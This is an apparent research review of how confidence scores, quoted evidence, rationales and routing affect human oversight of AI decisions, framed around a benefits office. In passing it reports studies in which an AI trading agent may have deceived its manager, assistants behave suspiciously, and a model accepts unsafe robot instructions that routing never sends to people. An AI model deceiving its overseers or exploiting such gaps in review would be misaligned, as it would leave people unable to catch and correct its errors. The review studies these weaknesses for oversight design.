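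The benefit seems to have come from selecting quotations, because search results alone made little difference even though people spent the longest on them. Quotations may also be useful when the system's verdict is wrong. A benefits system could find the right payroll record but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and an official who saw the record without that conclusion would have a better chance of reading it correctly.

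The group that saw arguments for both verdicts had the lowest accuracy. This is discouraging for evaluative AI, which also presents evidence for competing answers, but the test was weak. Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest one. Participants may have ignored the text.

### How strong is this result?

The improvement from quotations was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group, so one result of this size is weaker evidence. Quotations also did significantly better than the verdict with a confidence score (p = 0.043) and than the opposing arguments (p = 0.003). The difference between quotations and the full display was not significant.

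A further test, in which Jain and colleagues offered new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right, gave weaker support. People with quotations were right 72.4% of the time and people without help 68.9%, but the difference was not significant. The bonus also did not stop people from relying too much on the display with reasoning and verdicts.

The choice of cases put the confidence score at a disadvantage. Much of a score's value is that it separates a case with 98% confidence from one with 55%, but all 280 sentences had scores between 50% and 62%. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller displays did better than quotations. The result therefore applies best to an official who receives only the doubtful claims. An official who reviews every claim could still use the score to decide which ones to examine closely.

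### Combining people with the AI

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences on which its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280. This combination judged 89.3% of all the sentences correctly when people were unaided and 91.3% when they saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results suggest that such complementarity is uncommon in tasks where the AI alone beats people alone, as it did here.

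A benefits office that assigned one official to each claim could not expect the same gain. Individuals who saw quotations were right about 75% of the time on the 280 sentences, while their majority vote was right about 85% of the time. With one person per sentence, the combined accuracy would have been about 89.8%. The comparison with unaided people is also uneven, because some of those who saw quotations may have practised in earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the cutoff might work less well on new ones.

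The results changed with practice. In a later round, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 74.1%, slightly above the earlier group's accuracy with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores reduced accuracy to 70.0%. When the AI again decided the sentences above the cutoff, the AI and people together were right 90.5% of the time if people saw quotations and 90.3% if they worked unaided.

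One explanation is that practised people had learned to find good evidence themselves. If so, an agency with experienced staff may gain little from software that collects evidence they could easily find, while one that relies on temporary workers might gain more.

### What people use when they have both

Unlike in Jain and colleagues' study, everyone in *Show me the evidence* had access to both evidence and a score. The 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, a percentage showing how certain the AI was, and two documents that participants could open on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, then marked the information they had based that choice on.

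| Information | Share of decisions in which participants said they used it |
|---|---|
| Evidence documents | 67.8% |
| AI's explanation | 51.8% |
| AI's verdict | 41.1% |
| AI's certainty | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

People clearly valued the documents, but that doesn't show the documents improved their decisions. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, which is a fairly good result. But every group had both the documents and the score, so the experiment can't measure the effect of providing either one.

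People may also misjudge what influenced them. Participants said they used the AI's certainty in fewer than a third of their decisions, yet they accepted its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Some of the difference between these rates may be due to the high and low scores belonging to different claims.

Explanations reduced how much people read. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. The explanations quoted from the documents, so some people may have felt they had seen enough. Participants who saw explanations did not accept wrong verdicts significantly more often than those who didn't. But an official who reads only the quoted passages depends on the system to choose them fairly.

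The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In early trials, people could answer that question without the AI, so they concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to its output. The researchers then changed the question to make participants consider the output. When documents can settle a question and people have time to read them, an AI's recommendation may add little.

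### Why do people rarely open links?

Most people check far less often outside this kind of experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a source cited in an AI-written summary in only 1% of visits to results pages that included one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

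In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they checked its answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. These answers could be honest even if people very rarely click on cited sources, because someone who checks one answer in fifty still checks some of the time. People can also check by searching elsewhere, which click counts would miss.

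Links to sources can improve decisions even when most people ignore them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. When the AI gave no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73%. Written explanations without links increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

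Participants opened a link in only 22–28% of the tasks that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Those who opened links gave better answers, especially when the AI was wrong.

| What participants did | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Had no links | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Had links but opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Opened at least one link | 81.7% | 37.0% |

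Participants chose whether to open the links, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when the AI was wrong. Some may have missed the relevant passage, or trusted the AI over what they read. Opening a source is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has verified an answer.

People could spot some mistakes without a link. In one explanation, the AI said that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, then put the two populations at about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself, so they still usually missed or disregarded the contradiction.

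The effort of opening another page probably explains part of the gap in checking. In *Show me the evidence*, the documents opened beside the claim, so participants did not have to leave the task. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would probably skip a source if rushed. The interviewees tended to prefer quoted excerpts, which take less work to check than a bare link. Jain and colleagues also put their quotations on the screen.

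The task probably matters too. Participants in *Show me the evidence* had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether an AI's verdict was good enough to use, whereas someone using Google usually just wants an answer. Like the participants, an official has a duty to check, but may also have a long queue, which makes a quick answer more tempting.

Higher stakes alone do not seem to make people check the evidence. *Show me the evidence* reports that participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions opened links only about 7% of the time. But they were not deciding about their own health, and real patients might have been more careful.

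A confidence score could help by showing people when to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a detailed display of the AI's uncertainty clicked on links more often when the AI was wrong, though still in only about 20% of cases, compared with 12% when it was right. They also did about twice as many web searches when it was wrong. A comparison group without this display did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones.

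A high confidence score can have the opposite effect. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so they wouldn't need to. An official who believed this might not look at the payroll record, assuming the system had checked whose it was. Others thought the percentage showed how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source.

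### Do the findings apply to professionals?

Most of these participants were online workers or chatbot users with no special knowledge of the subject. The best comparison with professionals comes from the radiology experiment in which doctors ignored the overlap between their own information and an AI's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

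The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. These can help answer questions that an X-ray leaves open. For example, a patch on the X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, infection is a likely cause, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the judgment of five experienced specialists. The gain was small, just under one percentage point on an average gap of about 22 points. Some of it may reflect how the researchers set the standard, because the specialists had read the same histories.

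Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. It did narrow the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a low probability of an abnormality, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the probabilities also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

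Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two sources of information:

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds)

Here L is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent, and b and d are the weights a radiologist gives to the AI and to their own judgment. If L accounts for what the radiologist already knows, both weights should be 1. The radiologists gave their own judgment a weight close to 1 but gave the AI's prediction a lower weight.

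Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make its help harmful. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 16. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and arrives at 50%, which is too low but closer to the correct answer than 20%.

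Counting the same evidence twice can do harm because it may push a radiologist's estimate past the threshold for ordering a follow-up.

Clinical history carries less of this risk because much of it isn't visible on the X-ray. This may also explain why evidence helped the radiologists but not the practised fact-checkers, who could find the same web pages themselves. Even an experienced official might benefit from a payroll record they couldn't otherwise see, because it is more like the clinical history. This is only a plausible reading of two very different experiments, and no one has tested it on benefits officials.

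Professionals can also benefit from a score, as the child-protection teams in Colorado seem to have done. Their score did not use the new allegation they had just heard, whereas the radiologists' AI analysed the same image the radiologists were looking at.

Evidence may not help professionals catch an AI's mistakes if it only illustrates the AI's answer. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave 69 doctors, 25 of them radiologists, 12 chest X-rays each. For some X-rays, the doctors saw the AI's diagnosis and, for comparison, four images from other patients with that condition. When the AI was right, doctors with these images were correct 69% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw only the diagnosis, a difference well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 27% of the time with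 or without the images. The images showed what the suggested condition looks like, but they added no information about the patient and did not show what other conditions look like.

Professionals' reliance on a system also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first, they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They had the scans in front of them throughout. They may have learned that the AI's flags were usually right, or they may have begun to check them less carefully, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which.

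## Should the score decide which cases a person sees?

A score can be useful even if the overseer never sees it. An organisation can use it for routing, which means sending some cases to a person and letting the system settle the rest. Routing saves work, and it can also make decisions more accurate if people get the cases they judge better than the system does. Jain and colleagues used routing in their combination of people and AI, which judged 91.3% of sentences correctly when people saw quotations. Two larger tests in 2026 covered a wider range of tasks and found almost no gain.

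### How routing works

A benefits office would start with past claims whose correct outcome it knows. It would compare how often the system and the officials were right at each level of the system's confidence, and set a threshold where the system starts to do better, say 90%. For each new claim, the system produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score is 90% or higher, the answer stands. If it is lower, an official decides the claim, with or without seeing the system's answer.

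Routing changes the office's accuracy only on claims that either the system or the official would get right, but not both:

accuracy with routing = system's accuracy + errors corrected − errors introduced

Errors corrected are the share of all claims that the system got wrong and an official then decided correctly, while errors introduced are the share that the system got right and an official then decided wrongly. If officials correct the system on 5% of claims and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 6%, the office makes slightly more errors than if it had sent them no claims.

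Routing cases by score helps only if the score separates right outputs from wrong ones and people make different mistakes from the system. Suppose the system and the officials each get 80 of 100 claims right. If they get the same 20 wrong, no threshold can help, but if they get a different 20 wrong, perfect routing would get all 100 right.

### Two tests on varied tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions and collected answers from GPT-5-mini and 420 people recruited online. Some questions required specialist knowledge, web searches or reading a long text. Others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. They dropped 300 questions that the AI almost always got right, used 40% of the rest to set the thresholds, and tested routing on the remaining 952.

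With the best routing rules, 69.3% of answers were correct, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from no gain. Routing had little room to improve accuracy, because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The rules also left between 93% and 99% of questions to the AI.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave routing a better chance of working by choosing tasks on which both people and AI often fail. Their 3,957 items included instructions that a household robot should refuse and reports in which an AI agent might be deceiving its manager. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters and took a vote among three raters on each item.

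| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Vote among people | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right where the AI was wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Result of routing | 0.4 points above AI alone | 0.3 points below the better of people and AI, on average |

The AI in the second column is Claude Sonnet 4.6. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever Sonnet or people have one, would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. On the test items, a perfect router would have reached 79.1% choosing between Sonnet and people, compared with 74.9% choosing between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. The two models tended to make the same mistakes, so an agency can't fully replace its officials with a second AI.

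Real routers captured very little of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence score, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each one they used whichever routing rule did best on the test items, which overstates how well routing works, and the average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some pairings, however, did about 1 point better than the AI alone over all the test items together.

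### Why better calibration did not help

Recalibration changes the value of a score but not which cases share it. Suppose a system gives 95% to a group of claims and is right about only 80% of them. Recalibration relabels the whole group as 80%, including the claims the system got wrong. The office can now choose a more sensible threshold, but it still has to send all of these claims to officials or none of them. Xu and colleagues make the same point about their deception tasks, where every confidence score they tried had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so recalibration could not make the scores informative.

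The scores in the second test were better, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. But these figures may overstate how useful a score is within a single task, because a score can do well on a mixture of tasks just by being lower on the hard ones. An agency's system might be less confident about self-employed claimants than about students, but its scores might not show which self-employed claimants it has judged wrongly. Calibration has the same weakness. In the second test, recalibration reduced the average error across all tasks to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within individual tasks it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

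Deciding which cases to send to a person also requires knowing whether the person would do better, which the system's confidence does not directly measure. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which Sonnet gave inconsistent answers and either Sonnet or the raters, but not both, were right. On questions about cultural knowledge, the raters were right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On reasoning puzzles, the raters were right 11 times and Sonnet 17. Sending these doubtful cases to people would have improved accuracy on the cultural questions but reduced it on the puzzles.

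One alternative is to route cases by subject. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were better at spotting an assistant that manipulated its user socially, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues wrote these and similar patterns into instructions for a language model, which then chose who should answer each new question. This method scored about 1 point lower on average than the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The patterns from the first set of questions mostly did not hold in the second.

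### Should people see the system's answer once they have the case?

Routing depends on people correcting the system, so anything that makes them agree with its mistakes reduces the benefit. Shi and colleagues showed some raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. They put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not just pick the answer it was most confident in. On items Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On items Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, so an agency that tracked only the average would not notice the drop on items Sonnet got wrong.

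In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that the tips had played a part. The correct answer was that the report was not deceptive. Three raters working alone got this right, but three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers all chose its wrong answer. Sonnet's confidence was low enough that a router would have sent the item to a person, but that would have helped only if the person hadn't seen Sonnet's answers.

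Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the two conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where there is no gain from sending the question to a person.

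### When to automate and when to show the score

Routing has worked better on a single, uniform task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied how to divide fact-checking between people and GPT-4o. They first had 1,501 Americans judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web and saw the AI's calibrated probability that each statement was true.

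The researchers then plotted people's accuracy against the probability on the screen. If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, a person who follows the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When x was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by following the AI. They mostly gave too much weight to their own opinion. Between 33% and 69% they did better, and at 50% they were right 62% of the time. The best policy was therefore to automate the statements outside that range and send people the rest.

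A second experiment tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
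| People decide everything, with one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest without the probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest with the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Routing beat both full automation and full human review, and it took less than half the human time that full review did. Once the AI had settled the clear cases, showing people the probability made no significant difference, because the remaining statements all had probabilities fairly close to 50%. When people decided every case, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. An office whose officials must decide every claim therefore has more reason to display a score than one that has already used the score for routing.

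The radiology experiment supported the same conclusion. Radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment so poorly that Agarwal and colleagues concluded the best design would usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

The benefit of routing may shrink as systems improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access. The new model was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best policy would still send people about 14% of statements, but this would add only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same statements. The estimate assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

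### What about errors the system is confident about?

The main objection to routing is that nobody reviews the system's confident mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' robot task, Sonnet accepted 39 unsafe instructions that people correctly refused, and it did so in all five of its runs. Because its answers were unanimous, the router classed them as certain and did not send these cases to the people who would have corrected them. Across the safety and deception tasks, three routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made.

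A benefits office would face the same problem if it judged a claim on someone else's payroll record. If the record looked conclusive, the claim might score 98%, and no official would check the name. The office would also struggle to discover that its threshold was wrong, because officials would never see the claims above it.

The usual reply is to add random audits of the confident cases, but these are a poor way to protect individual claimants. Suppose the system settles 10,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. If officials audit a random 5%, they will review 500 claims and find about 10 errors, even if they catch every error in the sample. The other 190 will stay in place.

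The audits are useful because they measure the error rate. If the system had started to get 10% of its confident cases wrong, the same audit would find about 50 errors, and the office would know it had to raise the threshold or fix the system. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated that sending cases to people at random would hardly have improved accuracy in their experiment. But they also assume that developers can recalibrate a system as its cases change. That requires known outcomes across the whole range of scores, and audits are one way to get them.

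A small random sample can still miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claimants have several employers and the system is wrong about half of them. A 5% audit would include about five of these claimants and find two or three mistakes, which might not look like a pattern. The office could audit unusual groups more heavily if it knew which groups to look for.

An audit also depends on the auditor's own accuracy. Even without seeing Sonnet's suggestions, raters were right on little more than a third of the items it got wrong. An official auditing a case the system was confident about should therefore have more time and better evidence than in an ordinary review, and should form a view before seeing the system's answer.

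A stronger safeguard is to limit what the system can decide on its own. The benefits office could let it approve payments but have an official review every proposal to stop them, however high the confidence score. No family would lose its income because of an error nobody had reviewed. The office would need more staff time, and it would still miss improper claims that the system approved with a high score.

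### What does an overseer infer from being sent a case?

When the score decides which cases a person sees, the fact that a case was sent to them is evidence about its risk. Suppose 5% of all claims are improper, but the system pays the safest ones automatically and 40% of the remainder are improper. An official who knows only the 5% figure will be too trusting, while one who assumes that every claim they receive is fraudulent will be too harsh. The Dutch officials who received unexplained high-risk applications were in a similar position.

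Telling officials how the office selects their cases could help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky consider a policy in which the AI automatically accepts any statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true and sends people the rest. About 65% of the statements were true overall, but the share would be much lower among those sent to people. Participants who knew only the overall share were right on 61.2% of these statements. The researchers predict that people who knew the share for the statements they received would be right on 65.3%, although they did not test this policy.

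The official still has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, because the 40% already partly reflects payroll records like the one that caused the referral.

Random audits make the inference harder. Suppose an official's queue mixes 1,000 doubtful claims, of which 40% are improper, with 500 audited claims that the system was going to pay, of which 2% are improper. Overall, 27% of the queue is improper, which is too low for the doubtful claims and too high for the audited ones. Labelling the audits would solve that problem but would also reveal that the system was confident about them. In the first fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Officials might likewise rush the labelled audits and miss the confident errors that the audits are meant to find.

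## How does the information shown change the way people deliberate?

The information overseers see can change how they think about a case, even when it doesn't change how often they are right. An official who knows the system is confident may spend less time on a claim, open fewer records or look only for evidence that supports the flag. This matters when an office owes claimants reasons for its decisions, because an official who merely agreed with the system has no reason of their own to give.

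### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for the first number or answer a person sees to pull their later judgment towards it. Suppose an official would estimate a 40% chance that a claim is improper after reading only the file. If the screen shows an estimate of 80% before they open the file, they may settle on 65%.

An official who moves towards the score because the system has compared thousands of similar claims may be reasoning well, but one who moves only because they saw the 80% first is anchored. Both end up at 65%, so researchers can't identify anchoring just from seeing people move towards a system's output.

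A verdict can also change what people look for. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes how people may anchor on an AI's output and then favour evidence that confirms it. An official who first reads "improper" might find the undeclared wages in the payroll record and stop without checking whose name is on the record. Miller calls this fixation, which means searching for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others.

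### Judging the system or judging the case

According to Miller, people who use a decision tool make one judgment about the world, such as which disease explains a patient's symptoms, and another about the tool, such as whether its reasoning is sound. This suggests the hypothesis that people who see a score ask whether to trust it, while people who see evidence ask whether the conclusion is true. An official has a reason to check the name on the record when asking whether the claimant really earned the wages, but not when asking only whether the system is reliable.

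Two earlier results fit the hypothesis. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, workers used the AI's prediction more when its confidence was high, even if they didn't yet know what it had predicted, so they were evidently judging the AI. In early trials for *Show me the evidence*, people who could settle a claim by reading documents paid little attention to the AI.

Eye tracking provides some further support. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 nurses and ward managers to accept or decline six AI suggestions for changing a shift plan. In one version, each suggestion came with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing". With explanations, participants' median share of viewing time on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and their share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted about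 the same number of suggestions either way and were equally confident.

The explanations drew attention from the plan to the AI's advice. Part of this shift was inevitable because the explanations added text to read. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that participants had less need to check the plan themselves, but the study only counted how many suggestions they accepted and did not assess whether they were right to accept them.

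Other findings suggest that the difference between showing scores and showing evidence is less sharp. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which information about uncertainty led 17 lay people to think more analytically and rely less on the system. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw a detailed uncertainty display checked more links when the AI was wrong. A low score can evidently prompt someone to examine the case, at least if the evidence is easy to get to. A direct test would have one group think aloud while looking at a score and another while looking at the records.

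### When an explanation persuades

A written rationale can look like evidence while giving the overseer little to check. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such rationales on 228 people, 72 of them experts, who screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. The screeners decided whether each entry was good enough to advance. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

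Screeners who received AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When the AI recommended rejection on a measurable criterion, adding a rationale made no significant difference. When the criterion depended on personal judgment, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale was therefore more persuasive when screeners had less to check it against. It affected experts as much as non-experts.

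The extra agreement did not improve the screeners' decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the research, which compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations alone brought the decisions closer to the panel's, but recommendations with rationales did not, and screeners who read rationales rejected substantially more entries against the panel's opinion. The panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, and its opinion doesn't establish whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

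Okoone also reports the researchers' suggestion that a rejection can feel easier to justify than an approval, and that a rationale supplies a ready-made justification. This is a particular danger for an office that has to give reasons. A benefits official could paste a system's rationale that no person has checked into a letter stopping a payment.

Mouse tracking showed that screeners who clicked more while considering a rejection on a measurable criterion were more likely to overrule it, especially when they were shown a rationale for it. The rationale may have given them a specific claim to test, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for reasons to overrule the rejection.

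Rationales had a similar effect on a simpler task with known answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and an AI's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. People with neutral rationales followed the AI significantly more often than people without any, but none of the three types significantly changed accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The model wrote its rationales from the same table people saw, so the arguments added no new facts about the case.

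An explanation can also make people more confident in an answer without improving it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to choose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap.

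| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who also saw the AI's written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected more of its mistakes (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

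A likely reason, based on Fok and Weld's theory, is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. But this can't fully account for the result, because people who saw explanations written by human experts were right only 55.5% of the time. The experiment needs repeating because each group had just 20 people, but it is still good evidence that written explanations can help people reason about some tasks.

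### Giving up on "I don't know"

An overseer who can't judge a claim should say so and ask for another document or a colleague's opinion. People seem much less willing to do this once they have seen an AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about minor details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong.

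In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost anything for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Repeat with prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
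| People also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI's answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI only 9.2%. Yet in one experiment that measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

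Having money at stake made people more careful, but they still answered far too often. Under these payments, declining costs nothing, and answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the last experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 14% of questions right, declined 7%, and got about 79% wrong. This works out to an average loss of 6.5 cents a question, compared with 0.7 cents for people without AI.

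Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be outsourcing their judgment, whereas people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That argument is not entirely convincing, because someone who had found AI reliable on everyday questions had some reason to believe it here, and a person who believes an answer has no reason to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up doubt as readily when the AI is usually right.

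The experiments show that giving people the option to decline is not enough. If a benefits office added a "cannot tell" button, its officials might rarely use it if the word "improper" was already on the screen.

### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy for anchoring is to make people judge a case before they see the system's output. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for methods that make people stop and think. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three such methods, and Miller reports that they slightly reduced over-reliance, particularly on wrong recommendations. The methods did not significantly improve task performance, and participants liked them least.

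Schlicker and colleagues tested the method more rigorously in a randomised trial published in November 2026. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and gave an answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again before making a final decision.

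All participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But in the trial, the researchers set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and 0% for the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The AI was wrong on all ten, so the people who judged first ended up agreeing with a wrong answer almost half the time. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate during the trial, and they would have done better to keep them.

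Participants accepted wrong advice even after giving their own answers first, which suggests that anchoring isn't the main reason people do so. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Someone who has heard that a system is 96% accurate may reasonably take one disagreement as a sign of their own mistake, but this becomes less reasonable as disagreements accumulate. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

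The order of information may also have mattered. People who judged first received the AI's answer after hearing the sound, so the answer was fresher in their minds unless they replayed the recording, whereas the others heard the sound last.

The trial doesn't rule out cognitive forcing in other settings. The AI's accuracy always declined in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make the results for the last ten sounds hard to interpret. Participants also had little evidence besides the sound, and on average they rated their own skill as moderate. An official who has seen someone else's name on a payroll record has a much stronger reason to resist a wrong flag.

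Expertise may also help people resist an AI's influence, though the evidence is mixed. DHInsights describes a study of skin conditions in which clinicians were much harder to persuade than lay people when an AI's explanation contradicted their own judgment. But in the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference.

Having people judge a case before they see the system's output could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. It also leaves a record of each person's initial judgment, so an office could find out how often its officials abandon correct judgments.

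### Evidence without a recommendation

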